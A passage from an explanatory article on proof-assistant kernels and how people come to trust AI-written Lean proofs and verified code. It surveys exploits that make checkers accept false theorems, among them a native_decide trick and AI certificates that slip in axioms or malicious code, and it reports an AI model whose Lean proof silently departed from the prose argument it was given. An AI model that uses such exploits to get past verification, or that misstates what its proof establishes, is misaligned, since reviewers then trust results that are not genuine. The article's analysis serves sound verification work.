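# Small trusted proof checkers and the acceptance of AI-written proofs and verified code

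## Accepting a proof that nobody has read

A proof assistant is a program that lets people write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language and checks the proofs. The best known are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. In a proof assistant, a single component called the kernel determines what counts as a theorem. Mathematicians use these systems to confirm difficult results. Engineers use them to prove that a program meets its specification, as they have for the CompCert compiler and the seL4 operating-system kernel.

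AI systems now write such proofs too, and some are far too long for anyone to read. People still accept the results because a kernel has checked every step. How far this is justified depends on what the kernel checks and what is left to other programs and people.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in thirteen million lines

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026 a team of agents running on Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote a complete proof in Lean in about eleven days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that this proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas, and runs to about 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate. Reading all of it at one line per second, without sleeping,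 would take five months.

The people on the project occasionally told the agents what to do first. They wrote no mathematics, and their only line of Lean was the statement of the theorem. The agents stated the intermediate results, checked one another's statements and proved them.

They worked on a platform, Prove2Me, that checks each theorem separately and assumes the statements it depends on. When the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved on the evening of 17 August, nobody had yet checked the proofs together. The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems the next morning, and a day later built them as a single Lean project. That build fails unless the final theorem depends on exactly three standard axioms and not on `sorry`, which marks a missing proof in Lean. Two outside tools then checked the released files. Comparator, from the organization that develops Lean, confirmed that the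 theorem matches a reference statement and replayed the whole proof through Lean's kernel. Nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, also accepted every declaration; Anthropic ran it with small published patches for speed.

To be sure that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved, a person has to read its statement and little else of the mathematics. Along the way, the agents proved only restricted versions of several famous results, and the project's documentation advises against citing these as the general theorems. The restrictions cannot weaken the conclusion, because the final statement uses only concepts already defined in Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics. A badly chosen intermediate definition can make a step unprovable and waste the agents' time, but it cannot change what the final statement means.

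Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, leads a separate project to formalize the theorem. He reviewed Claude's proof and concluded that it holds "with no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics", according to Anthropic's announcement, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. However, Anthropic published the files without comments, and according to the documentation, the proof "has not been refereed as mathematics". The company does not think that a formal proof should replace a readable one.

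### The other AI-written proofs of 2026

In Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Buzzard describes how little he read in one such case. In July 2026 a colleague sent him a 12-page paper in which an AI system answered a 60-year-old question from the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck with a counterexample. Buzzard declined to read the paper and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later he had one, which was 1,076 lines long and also written by AI. Because Lean is also a programming language, he scanned the file to make sure it would not delete anything on his computer. Then he confirmed that the theorem used only concepts from Mathlib, that it stated a counterexample, and that the proof compiled. These checks took him less than five minutes.

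The method does not depend on the length of the proof. Earlier that summer, an OpenAI model had written 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks to formalize a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős. Mathlib has 2.3 million lines and took nine years. Reservoir's *erdos-unit-distance-comparator*, a package for rechecking a disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, directs auditors to a single file that defines the number of pairs of points at distance 1 and states the theorem.

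OpenAI's own releases are larger, and their status is more mixed. Quartz (2026) reported that in August the company published ten results with a 249-page manuscript and Lean proofs that contain no `sorry`. OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On 8 September it announced a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid motion can break down when the motion starts smoothly. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, and the model GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean.

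Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the paper with the Lean code in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that the two contain different arguments. One estimate in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function by m + 4 derivatives of another; the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, because its proof sums a different series. They reproduced this mismatch with a school-level example. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a correct proof with the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Such a Lean proof supports the theorem but does not show that the accompanying prose proof is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according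 to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems and, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, promised Lean versions of "many of the proofs". *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean proof at 42 per cent. Acceptance of the rest still depends on readers. The need for readers was clear within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

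When a result has a Lean proof, the reader only has to check the formal statement. The most striking paper in the release is 199 pages long and claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The zeros of this function govern the spacing of the primes. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, which Leech and colleagues think leaves little room for rigging. But when they wrote on 10 October, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the release match the original problems.

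On 26 October, OpenAI announced a further result, about the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory in physics. It has shared the 1,147-page proof only with a committee of five physicists. Until the committee releases it, outsiders can't read the proof or run a checker on it.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

Multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 takes several minutes with pencil and paper and gives 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. Someone who has only the product and tries primes in order as divisors must test more than ten million of them before reaching the smaller factor. Faster factoring methods also slow down steeply as the number grows, while multiplication stays quick. The person who multiplies the factors doesn't need to know whether they came from long research or a lucky guess.

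A formal proof is easier to check than to find. An author must choose each step from endless possibilities, most of which lead nowhere, while a checker only has to confirm that each step obeys a rule. The Fermat agents produced about six billion tokens (word fragments) over eleven days, whereas a clean build of the finished proof, in which Lean checks everything from scratch, takes 5 hours and 52 minutes. That is still a heavy computation, on 96 processor cores and 512 GiB of memory, but it requires no insight, and any sceptic with the hardware can repeat it.

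A referee must understand an ordinary mathematical proof in order to check it, because mathematicians leave out whatever an expert can fill in. Wiles first presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Two months into an intensive review, a reviewer asked a question that exposed a critical gap, and Wiles needed a year to close it, in the end with Richard Taylor's help.

### What the basic terms mean

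A formal proof is a finite series of steps in a formal language. Each step is either an axiom, which is a statement the system accepts without proof, or follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule. Lean's three standard axioms are general principles of logic, such as the principle that two propositions are equal if each implies the other.

Leonardo de Moura, who started the Lean project in 2013, illustrates the use of Lean with the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. The Lean text first defines "n is odd" to mean that n = 2k + 1 for some natural number k. The proof then uses 2k² + 2k as the corresponding number for the square, and the remaining step is to prove the identity (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. The kernel checks the finished proof.

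Suppose the author had mistyped the definition as n = 2k. The theorem would still be provable, since (2k)² = 2(2k²), and the kernel would accept the proof. But the theorem would be about even numbers, despite having "odd" in its name. Such an error is a misformalization, a formal statement that does not express what its author meant. A soundness bug, by contrast, is a fault in the checker that lets it accept something that does not follow from the axioms by the rules. Real checkers have had such bugs, and one accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers.

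When a theorem is about a program, the formal statement of what the program must do is called its specification. The developers of Lean give a recent example in which an AI system converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean. The system then proved that, at every compression level, compressing and then decompressing any data within a given size limit returns exactly the same data. This guarantee is valuable, but it does not cover everything people want from a compression library, since a pair of programs that merely copied their input would satisfy it without making the data any smaller.

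The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold: the checker, the compiler that translated it, the hardware, and any unproved assumptions. It can be larger than the kernel's size would lead one to expect. Comparator, for example, needs an existing Lean installation, a sandbox program and a tool that exports the proof (Reservoir, *Comparator*).

### From the intended claim to the hardware

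A chain of steps connects the claim a person has in mind to a result or a running program, and each step depends on the one before. The steps for the Fermat proof and the compression library are as follows.

| Link | Fermat's Last Theorem | The compression library |
|---|---|---|
| Intended claim | No positive integers solve the equation for n > 2 | Decompression restores the original data |
| Formal statement | One line of Lean | One theorem about compressing and decompressing |
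| Proof | 13 million lines, by AI agents | A Lean proof, by an AI system |
| Kernel | Lean's kernel and nanoda | Lean's kernel |
| Proved program | None | The library, written in Lean |
| Compiled binary | The kernels in executable form | The library in executable form |
| Hardware | The machines that ran the check | The machines that run the library |

Accepting a proof that nobody has read is reasonable on three conditions: the checker accepts only what follows from the axioms, the formal statement means what its author intended, and, for verified code, the program that runs is the one the proof is about.

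The mathematician Terence Tao warned in February 2026 that an AI-written Lean certificate can be worthless if it adds axioms beyond the standard three or tampers with Lean through malicious code. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published since then by the security firm Trail of Bits, presents a short, absurd proof that Lean marked as correct. The proof uses a command, `native_decide`, that answers a question by running compiled code and adds the answer as an axiom. For one operation on text, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code gave a non-empty one. Together these results yield a contradiction, from which every statement follows, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel made no error, because the false statement entered as an axiom. Anyone who asked Lean to list the theorem's axioms would have seen a fourth one. Lean's developers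 fixed the fault within five days.

Tao also warned that subtle errors in a formal statement can make a claim provable on a technicality, especially when an AI system wrote the statement as well as the proof. A kernel cannot catch these errors because it checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement, not whether the statement matches what its author intended. A person can check the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem by reading one line, but a specification for a large program may run to many pages and take serious work to read.

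Whether the proof covers the code that actually runs matters most for software. The theorem about the compression library concerns functions in Lean, but users run machine code that a compiler made from them, and a fault in that compiler could undo the guarantee. Engineers have some choice about which translator to trust. SampCert is a set of programs that draw the random noise used to protect privacy in statistics. Its designers proved them correct in Lean, and Amazon's cloud service runs them. A purpose-built extractor produces the deployed code, so the trusted computing base contains that extractor instead of Lean's compiler. The problem also affects pure mathematics, because a kernel is a program that some compiler translated and some processor ran.

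## How a kernel checks a proof

In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997), the computer scientist Robert Pollack imagined announcing a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and asked how a reader could use it as evidence for the theorem. He said the reader needs to know both whether the supposed proof is a derivation in the stated formal system and whether the statement it derives is the theorem. He proposed independent checking to answer the first question.

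On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the claim that every non-trivial zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part 1/2. He had found it with Claude, and he published roughly 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional proof. A day later, the organization that develops Lean said it had run the code through its checker and had "full confidence" in the result, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

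A tool that checks proofs must itself be checked, and if another tool does that, it must be checked too. Barendregt (2007) concludes in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry* that the last tool in this series has to be simple, because otherwise the series never ends.

### The de Bruijn criterion

The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn built the first system of this kind. In *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, he credits Leibniz and Boole with the much older hope of replacing thought by a kind of algebra, though neither had the means to take it far. In the late 1960s de Bruijn began to design Automath, a formal language and a program to check texts written in it. Geuvers and Nederpelt write in *N.G. de Bruijn's contribution to the formalization of mathematics* (2013) that nobody before him had developed a language that could express a whole mathematical subject,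 including its definitions, theorems and complete proofs. Automath eventually checked every proposition in Edmund Landau's textbook on the construction of the real numbers.

In *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, Barendregt and Wiedijk (2005) gave the name "de Bruijn criterion" to the requirement that a proof assistant offer "the possibility of independent checking by a small program". The program can be small even when the proof takes up several megabytes, because there are few logical rules. Anyone who doubts the proof assistant can run a different checker on the same proof.

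The rules have to be simple enough for outsiders to implement. Pollack's *More on conclusiveness of proofs* uses the example of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Its proof relies on a computer to check many cases. A sceptic could write a second program to test the cases, but would have to master all the argument's technicalities. If the original program instead wrote out a proof in a formal system with few rules, colleagues and referees could write checkers for that system without knowing anything about maps.

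### A proof term, checked step by step

The kernels of Rocq and Lean check proof terms, which are expressions whose types are the statements they prove. In programming, an expression's type determines how one can use it. For example, 7 has the type "natural number", and a function from numbers to text has a different type. The logic of Rocq and Lean also treats propositions as types, and the proofs of a proposition as values of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair of a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* explains this correspondence for programmers. In the simplest case, an example from Zucker's *proof objects*, the function that returns its input unchanged proves that A implies A.

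Consider the statement that "A and B" implies "B and A", or A ∧ B → B ∧ A in symbols. A proof has to turn any pair of type A ∧ B into a pair of type B ∧ A, so it swaps the two parts:

`fun h : A ∧ B => pair (second h) (first h)`

This term is a function whose input is called h. Given that A and B are propositions, the kernel works out the term's type from the types of its parts.

| Expression | Type | Rule |
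|---|---|---|
| `h` | A ∧ B | Inside a function, the input has its declared type |
| `second h` | B | If p has type P ∧ Q, then `second p` has type Q |
| `first h` | A | If p has type P ∧ Q, then `first p` has type P |
| `pair (second h) (first h)` | B ∧ A | If x has type P and y has type Q, then `pair x y` has type P ∧ Q |
| the whole function | A ∧ B → B ∧ A | If an input of type P gives a result of type Q, the function has type P → Q |

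Finally, the kernel compares the type in the last row with the statement to be proved. They match, so the statement is a theorem. If the author had forgotten to swap the parts, the function would have had type A ∧ B → A ∧ B and the comparison would have failed. The kernel did not have to search, because the form of each expression determined which rule applied.

Longer proofs also depend heavily on the rule for applying functions. If f has type P → Q and x has type P, then f(x) has type Q. Logicians call this rule modus ponens, which lets us conclude Q from "P implies Q" and P. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) use it to show that implications can be chained. Given a proof f of A → B and a proof g of B → C, the function that takes x to g(f(x)) proves A → C. Their checker handles proofs that machine code from an untrusted supplier is safe to run. The supplier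 provides only the proof, and the axioms, the rules and the statement of the theorem must come from a trusted source.

People rarely write proof terms by hand. They usually give commands called tactics, such as one that splits a goal in two, and the proof assistant builds the term from these. Rocq's manual points out that users can load plugins with complicated tactics without worrying about bugs in them, since the kernel has to check whatever the tactics produce. The same holds when an AI system writes the tactics.

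### Theorems without stored proofs

Robin Milner's LCF architecture gives similar protection without proof terms. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) traces the design to a shortage of memory. Milner's first proof assistant, Stanford LCF, stored proofs in full. In 1972 it ran on a machine that served dozens of researchers and could address little more than one megabyte. For its successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep the theorems and discard their proofs. Mike Gordon, who wrote a history of the project, compared this to a lecturer rubbing out the earlier parts of a proof to make room on a small blackboard for the later ones.

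To ensure that every stored theorem came from a proof, Milner made "theorem" an abstract data type, a type whose values other code can create only through a fixed set of functions. In an LCF system, these functions are the rules of inference, and the only theorems available at the start are the axioms. The programming language rejects any other attempt to make a theorem. The kernel is the code that defines this type.

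In such a system, the proof of A ∧ B → B ∧ A is a series of five function calls. In logical notation, a theorem's assumptions go to the left of ⊢.

1. Assuming A ∧ B returns the theorem A ∧ B ⊢ A ∧ B.
2. Taking the right half of that theorem returns A ∧ B ⊢ B.
3. Taking its left half returns A ∧ B ⊢ A.
4. Joining these two results returns A ∧ B ⊢ B ∧ A.
5. Moving the assumption into the statement returns ⊢ A ∧ B → B ∧ A.

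The reasoning is the same as in the table above, but here the system checks each step as it performs it. Afterwards it needs to keep only the last theorem, which contains no record of its proof.

| | De Bruijn criterion | LCF architecture |
|---|---|---|
| What the system stores | The complete proof | The theorem |
| What a sceptic must trust | A checker of the sceptic's choice, and the logic | The system's own kernel, the programming language that protects it, and the logic |
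| What an outsider can recheck | The stored proof, with any suitable checker | The proof script, by running it again in the same system |

People do not always distinguish the de Bruijn criterion from the LCF architecture. Rocq's manual describes the criterion as keeping a small, clearly bounded trusted part inside a larger system, which LCF systems also do. Barendregt and Wiedijk's definition also requires that an outsider be able to check the proof elsewhere. Paulson, who created the LCF-style proof assistant Isabelle, accordingly calls the LCF architecture an alternative to the criterion.

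The practical difference is smaller than the table suggests. An LCF system can record its steps when someone wants them. The OpenTheory project defines a file format for proofs from HOL Light and related systems, and in a mailing-list discussion that included Makarius (2016), Pollack named HOL Zero as a separate checker for some of these systems. People who run Lean without exporting the proof get only part of the benefit of its proof terms. In *What is the kernel?*, the developer ammkrn explains that they are also trusting parts of Lean outside the kernel, including the elaborator. An exported proof can go to a checker that shares no code with Lean.

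An LCF kernel and the code that uses it normally run as one program, separated only by the programming language's type rules. *The Supervisionary proof-checking kernel* (2022) explores using the processor's privilege levels instead, to protect the proof kernel from other code much as they protect an operating-system kernel.

### Computation, universes and inductive types

Rocq and Lean need much more than the rules for pairs and functions. Both use a form of dependent type theory, in which types can depend on values. For each n, "list of length n" is a different type and "n is odd" is a different proposition. Their variant is essentially the calculus of inductive constructions, which, according to *50 years of proof assistants*, arose when researchers added inductive definitions to an earlier system.

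Because types contain values, the kernel has to compute in order to compare them. Suppose a function expects a list of length 4 and receives one of length 2 + 2. A symbol-by-symbol comparison of the two types would fail. These systems build the natural numbers from 0 with a successor operation S, so 2 is S(S(0)). They define addition by the equations n + 0 = n and n + S(m) = S(n + m). The kernel uses these equations to turn 2 + S(S(0)) into S(2 + S(0)), then into S(S(2 + 0)), and finally into S(S(2)), which is 4. It then treats the two types as the same. The same computation lets a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 consist only of the principle that everything equals itself.

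None of these steps appears in the proof term. Andrej Bauer, a mathematician who develops proof assistants, stresses in Mathematics and Computation's *What is a formal proof?* that Rocq's stored terms are "missing large subtrees of equality reasoning". He regards the terms as instructions from which a checker can rebuild the proof, and the complete derivation exists only while the checker is running.

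Counting with S is far too slow for large numbers. The product of the two primes in the earlier factoring example is greater than 10²⁰, so no computer could build it one successor at a time. ammkrn lists optional extensions that let the kernel work directly on ordinary numerals and text. Anyone who uses them usually also has to trust a library for large-number arithmetic.

The kernel must also track universe levels. Types themselves have types, and a type of all types that contained itself would cause a contradiction similar to Russell's paradox of the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. Rocq and Lean therefore arrange types in a hierarchy of universes. The type of natural numbers belongs to Type 0, Type 0 belongs to Type 1, and so on. A type that ranges over everything in Type 0, such as the type of functions that take a type and return the identity function on it, belongs to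 Type 1. Propositions are an exception, since the statement "for every proposition p, p implies p" ranges over all propositions but is still a proposition. General definitions leave their levels as variables, so the kernel has to compare expressions such as u + 1 and the maximum of u and v.

Inductive types require the most elaborate checks. An author defines an inductive type by listing its constructors, which are the ways to build its values. The natural numbers have the constructors 0 and S (successor). Lean's kernel uses the constructors to generate a recursor, the rule for doing induction and recursion on the new type. The recursor for the natural numbers takes a proof of P(0) and a function that turns a proof of P(n) into a proof of P(n + 1), for any n. It returns a proof of P(n) for every n. The kernel also needs rules for computing with the recursor. At 0, the recursor returns the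 proof of P(0), and at n + 1 it applies the function to the result for n. Rocq's kernel instead accepts recursive functions directly and has to check that they terminate.

Some lists of constructors would make the logic inconsistent. Let False be the proposition that has no proofs, and suppose someone declares a type Bad with a single constructor, `mk`, which turns any function from Bad to False into a value of Bad. Every value of Bad then has the form mk(g), where g is a function from Bad to False. Define a function f that takes mk(g) to g(mk(g)). The result is a proof of False, so f is a function from Bad to False, and mk(f) is a value of Bad. Then f(mk(f)) is a proof of False, from which one can prove anything.

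The kernel prevents this by rejecting any constructor that takes a function whose input is the new type. Aesop's developers, who maintain a library that searches for proofs in Lean, once wanted a type that broke the rules for inductive types, so they marked it as unsafe, which let them use it in the search code but not in a proof. Lean's developers still add to these checks. Lean's August release notes (2026) describe a new restriction on how a type may occur in its own declaration, which was added because the kernel did not examine some places where forbidden occurrences could appear.

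### How large the kernels are

In *Proof Checking the Proof Checker*, a research proposal from 2006 or later, Wiedijk gives the sizes of five kernels in thousands of lines but does not say whether these counts include comments. Appel and colleagues left blank lines and comments out of their count.

| Checker | Lines of code | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | 700 | Wiedijk, 2006 or later |
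| Checker for safe machine code | under 2,700 | Appel and colleagues, 2003 |
| Isabelle | 5,000 | Wiedijk, 2006 or later |
| HOL4 | 6,000 | Wiedijk, 2006 or later |
| ProofPower | 7,000 | Wiedijk, 2006 or later |
| Coq (now Rocq) | 14,000 | Wiedijk, 2006 or later |

These figures are old, and Rocq especially has changed a great deal since. *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*, in Science News, reports that HOL Light's kernel has fewer than 500 lines, few enough for people to check by hand. Nanoda, the independent Lean kernel that accepted the Fermat proof, has under 5,000 lines of Rust. Its size gives some idea of how much code Lean's logic needs, although Lean's official kernel is a separate program in C++.

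Unlike the other figures, the 2,700 lines reported by Appel and colleagues cover their whole trusted computing base, apart from the hardware and the system that runs it. Of these, 1,865 lines specify the logic, the instructions of a Sparc processor and what it means for a program to be safe. The remaining lines, fewer than 850, are the checker itself, a C program that uses no libraries and is short enough for someone to inspect in machine code. HOL Light's kernel is about as short, but it depends on the compiler and runtime system of the OCaml language, which its line count leaves out.

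John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, told students at the ITP School 2023 that a theorem prover becomes much more reliable when its correctness depends on only a small amount of code. Wiedijk estimates that production software has around two bugs per thousand lines. At that rate, HOL Light's kernel would have one or two bugs and Coq's would have 28. The true number of soundness bugs should be far lower, because developers examine kernels much more carefully than ordinary software and many kernel bugs would cause a crash or the rejection of a good proof. Still, the ratio between the two estimates is a fair reason to prefer the smaller kernel.

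### The dispute over rich kernels

In July 2026, Paulson asked in the Machine Logic post *Why is it all in the kernel?* why Lean and Rocq put so much into their kernels. He was responding to a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which exploited the Lean kernel's incomplete handling of certain inductive types (Lean release notes, 2026). Paulson argued that only the systems that store proofs seem to need everything in the kernel. He did not claim that his own system, Isabelle, was immune, since people have found soundness bugs in it too.

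Isabelle and HOL Light also have inductive types and recursive functions, but their kernels have no built-in support for them. Code outside the kernel defines each new type in terms of simpler notions and proves its induction rule using only the basic rules of inference. If that code contains a mistake, the proof fails and the user gets an error message, whereas a mistake in the corresponding part of Lean's kernel can produce a false theorem.

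Defenders of rich kernels reply that computation makes some large proofs feasible. To prove that a large number is prime in Rocq or Lean, for example, someone can write a function that tests for primality and prove once that a number is prime whenever the function returns "true". The proof for a particular number is then a very short term, and the kernel runs the function to check it. Georges Gonthier used this technique, called proof by reflection, for the four-colour theorem in Coq. He proved that his case-checking programs were correct and let the kernel run them. An LCF system can do the same calculation, but it must perform every step as a separate inference, which takes much longer.

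Bauer adds a more philosophical defence in another post on his blog, Mathematics and Computation (2016). He argues that every logic already depends on manipulating symbols, because applying a rule means substituting one expression into another, and that substitution is close to a full programming language. If he is right, every kernel does some computation, and the disagreement is about how much to include.

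Defenders also argue that computation keeps independent checking practical. Stored proofs must be small enough to save and send, they say, which is possible only if the checker redoes the routine calculations. *A Qualitative Analysis of Kernel Extension for Higher Order Proof Checking* (2024) studies how extra kernel rules shorten proofs but change the work of checking them. Paulson is unimpressed by the emphasis on stored proofs, noting that Coq users have long relied on tricks to reduce the burden of storing them.

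Bauer defends computation but doubts that stored proofs matter much in practice. He observes that Coq users download one another's scripts and run them again instead of exchanging the compiled files that contain proof terms. He thinks a second implementation of the kernel adds more confidence than a complete record of the steps. Günter Rote objected in the comments that complete records are not as unwieldy as Bauer supposes. His example was Flyspeck, the formal proof of Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. A record of its elementary steps compressed to about 100 megabytes, and Rote cited a report that it ran much faster than the original scripts.

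Flyspeck complicates the case for both small and rich kernels. Most of it was checked in HOL Light, which shows that a small kernel is compatible with independent rechecking even for a very large proof. But HOL Light had to carry out each step individually before it could be recorded, and the record might be far larger for a proof that depends on as much computation as Gonthier's. The case for a rich kernel is therefore strongest for proofs that involve heavy calculation. It is weaker for inductive types, which Isabelle and HOL Light have left out of their kernels for decades.

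Bauer's preference for scripts also assumes that the author and the reader are cooperating. He says the requirements are completely different when the recipient of a proof cannot trust the sender. A script is a program, and running a stranger's program is risky. A reader can avoid that risk by checking an exported proof term instead.

### What checking adds to belief

Paulson thinks neither architecture is enough to convince a sceptic, because both ignore the text the author wrote. An independent checker is still "a great heap of computer code", and a mathematician who distrusts computers has no reason to believe it. He wants proof scripts to be readable, with the intermediate claims written out. Readers can then also spot a wrong definition, because the steps of the proof will not follow the expected reasoning. In the 2016 mailing-list discussion, Mark Adams replied that readability does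 not help much when a proof relies on highly automated steps, as large parts of Flyspeck do. It helps even less with millions of lines of uncommented Lean.

Pollack's answer to his own question was more modest. In the same discussion, he accepted that millions of lines of code on real hardware cannot give absolute certainty, and said that independent checking goes some way towards better confidence. In his 1997 paper, he had already conceded that believing a machine-checked proof requires empirical knowledge about the physical world, such as the knowledge that the computer worked as it should. No checker removes this requirement, which does not apply to a reader who follows an ordinary proof.

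## Soundness bugs found in kernels

A kernel's record of soundness bugs is part of the evidence for whether to trust it. Rocq, Lean, Isabelle and HOL Light have all had such bugs, so even a kernel of a few hundred lines can have them. Until recently the systems' developers and expert users found most of these bugs, but in 2026 AI systems began to find them too.

### Why one proof of False is enough

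People who find a soundness bug usually demonstrate it by proving False, the proposition that should have no proof. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaboration in Lean, points out that a proof of False gives a proof of any other statement.

In Rocq and Lean, a proof of False yields a proof of any proposition because of how inductive types work. A recursor requires one case per constructor, and False is an inductive type with no constructors. Its recursor therefore requires no cases, and from a proof of False it returns a proof of whatever proposition the user names. The same short term would prove Fermat's Last Theorem and its negation. In HOL Light and Isabelle, False is defined as the claim that every proposition holds, so a user can prove any particular proposition by substituting it.

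If a bug lets a kernel accept a false equation such as 0 = 1, the kernel will also accept a proof of False. A function on the natural numbers can return True at 0 and False everywhere else. Equal inputs give equal outputs, so 0 = 1 implies True = False, and because True has a proof, so does False. A bug in the multiplication of large numbers can therefore make every statement provable.

In practice, a soundness bug casts doubt only on theorems whose proofs give the faulty code input that triggers the bug, and most proofs never do.

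### Rocq's list of critical bugs

Rocq's developers keep a public list of such bugs. The edition released with version 8.20, Coq's *critical-bugs.md*, covers stable releases since 8.0 and predates the discoveries of 2026. For most bugs, it gives the component, the affected versions, the finder and the risk of triggering the bug by chance. It contains 49 fixed bugs and six unfixed ones. By Wiedijk's rule of thumb, a kernel the size of Coq's in his day would have 28 bugs of all kinds. The two counts are only roughly comparable, because the list spans two decades of changing code and includes some bugs outside the kernel, but they do not suggest that developers' extra care had made critical bugs rare.

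Nineteen of the fixed bugs were in Rocq's code for evaluating expressions. Rocq can evaluate an expression step by step, run it on a virtual machine, or compile it to native machine code. Fifteen of the nineteen bugs were confined to the virtual machine and the native compiler, which are there to make evaluation faster. Rocq's separate checker, coqchk, has neither, and sixteen of the nineteen bugs did not affect it. Defenders of rich kernels have to weigh such bugs against the large calculations these kernels make possible.

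Some of these faults were very simple. The virtual machine confused constructors in any type with more than 256 of them. Once a kernel treats two different constructors as the same, a user can prove both that they are equal and that they are not. The native compiler translated `α` and `__U03b1_` into the same OCaml name, which was enough to equate True with False. In Coq 8.10.0 to 8.10.2, the code that emulates larger integers on 32-bit machines multiplied incorrectly. The developers rated that bug critical because it made every calculation with Coq's big-number library wrong on those machines.

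Lean's kernel uses GMP, a common arithmetic library, to compute with large numbers. GMP versions before 6.3.0 have bugs that can make Lean accept incorrect results in unusual cases. Lean's portable Linux releases had been using 6.1.2, according to the notes for Lean 4.33.1. Since August 2026, Lean has required GMP 6.3.0 or later. By default, its kernel also rejects any number that takes up more than 128 megabytes.

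The same release fixed a bug in Lean's runtime, below the level of the logic. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory to determine when it can reuse the space. The counter had 32 bits, and on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make it overflow, causing the runtime to release an object still in use. The attacker could then exploit this to prove False. The bug did not affect kernels that do not run on Lean's runtime.

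### Recursion that does not end

Rocq's kernel has to check that recursive functions terminate. Without this check, a user could declare a function f that returns a proof of False for every number n, and define it as f(n) = f(n). The types match because both sides have type False, so f(0) would prove False. Rocq therefore requires each recursive call to take a smaller piece of the original argument, a rule called the guard condition.

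Recursive calls can be hard for a proof checker to trace. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint*, an advisory from a company that catalogues security flaws, describes a recursive function that passes itself to a second recursive function, which then calls it on an argument that is not smaller. If the second function was an ordinary definition, Rocq unfolded it and found the bad call, but it did not follow the call through a recursive function. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* describes a related fault in functions that call one another. When Rocq decided that an argument never changed, it checked only each function's calls to itself, so it missed an argument that grew as one function called another.

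Version 9.2.0 fixed both faults but not a third, described in VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport*. It involves a function that rewrites its argument using an equality between types. The rewriting can alter the information Rocq uses to decide which pieces are smaller, and Rocq did not recheck that information. Fixes also take time to reach users. Red Hat (2026) opened a tracker for the self-passing bug on 24 August and closed it on 6 October, when packages of Rocq 9.3.0 were ready.

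Sometimes the code correctly implements a faulty rule. An older version of Coq's guard condition was inconsistent with the principle that equivalent propositions are equal, which is one of Lean's standard axioms. A Coq library about sets assumed this principle, and according to Coq's list, the library had been inconsistent from the beginning without anyone knowing. The developers tightened the guard condition in 2014.

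### Universe levels

Seven of the fixed bugs on the list concern universe levels, which prevent a type from containing itself. In Coq 8.10, the kernel simplified "two levels above Set" to "one level above Set", where Set is the lowest universe of ordinary data. Merging these levels created a universe that belonged to itself. Users were unlikely to hit the bug, because Coq's ordinary commands replace such expressions with fresh variables before they reach the kernel.

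Another universe bug lasted from May 2006 to August 2019. It affected a feature that lets one definition, such as that of lists, be used at many universe levels. Coq and coqchk both failed to record some of the restrictions that such a definition places on its levels. The developers thought the risk of someone triggering the bug by chance was moderate. Three months after the repair, they had to fix another flaw in the same feature.

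Rocq also lets users turn off universe checking. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026) records that when a user did this inside a module, Rocq up to version 9.2.0 did not fully restore checking after the module ended.

### Remembered answers

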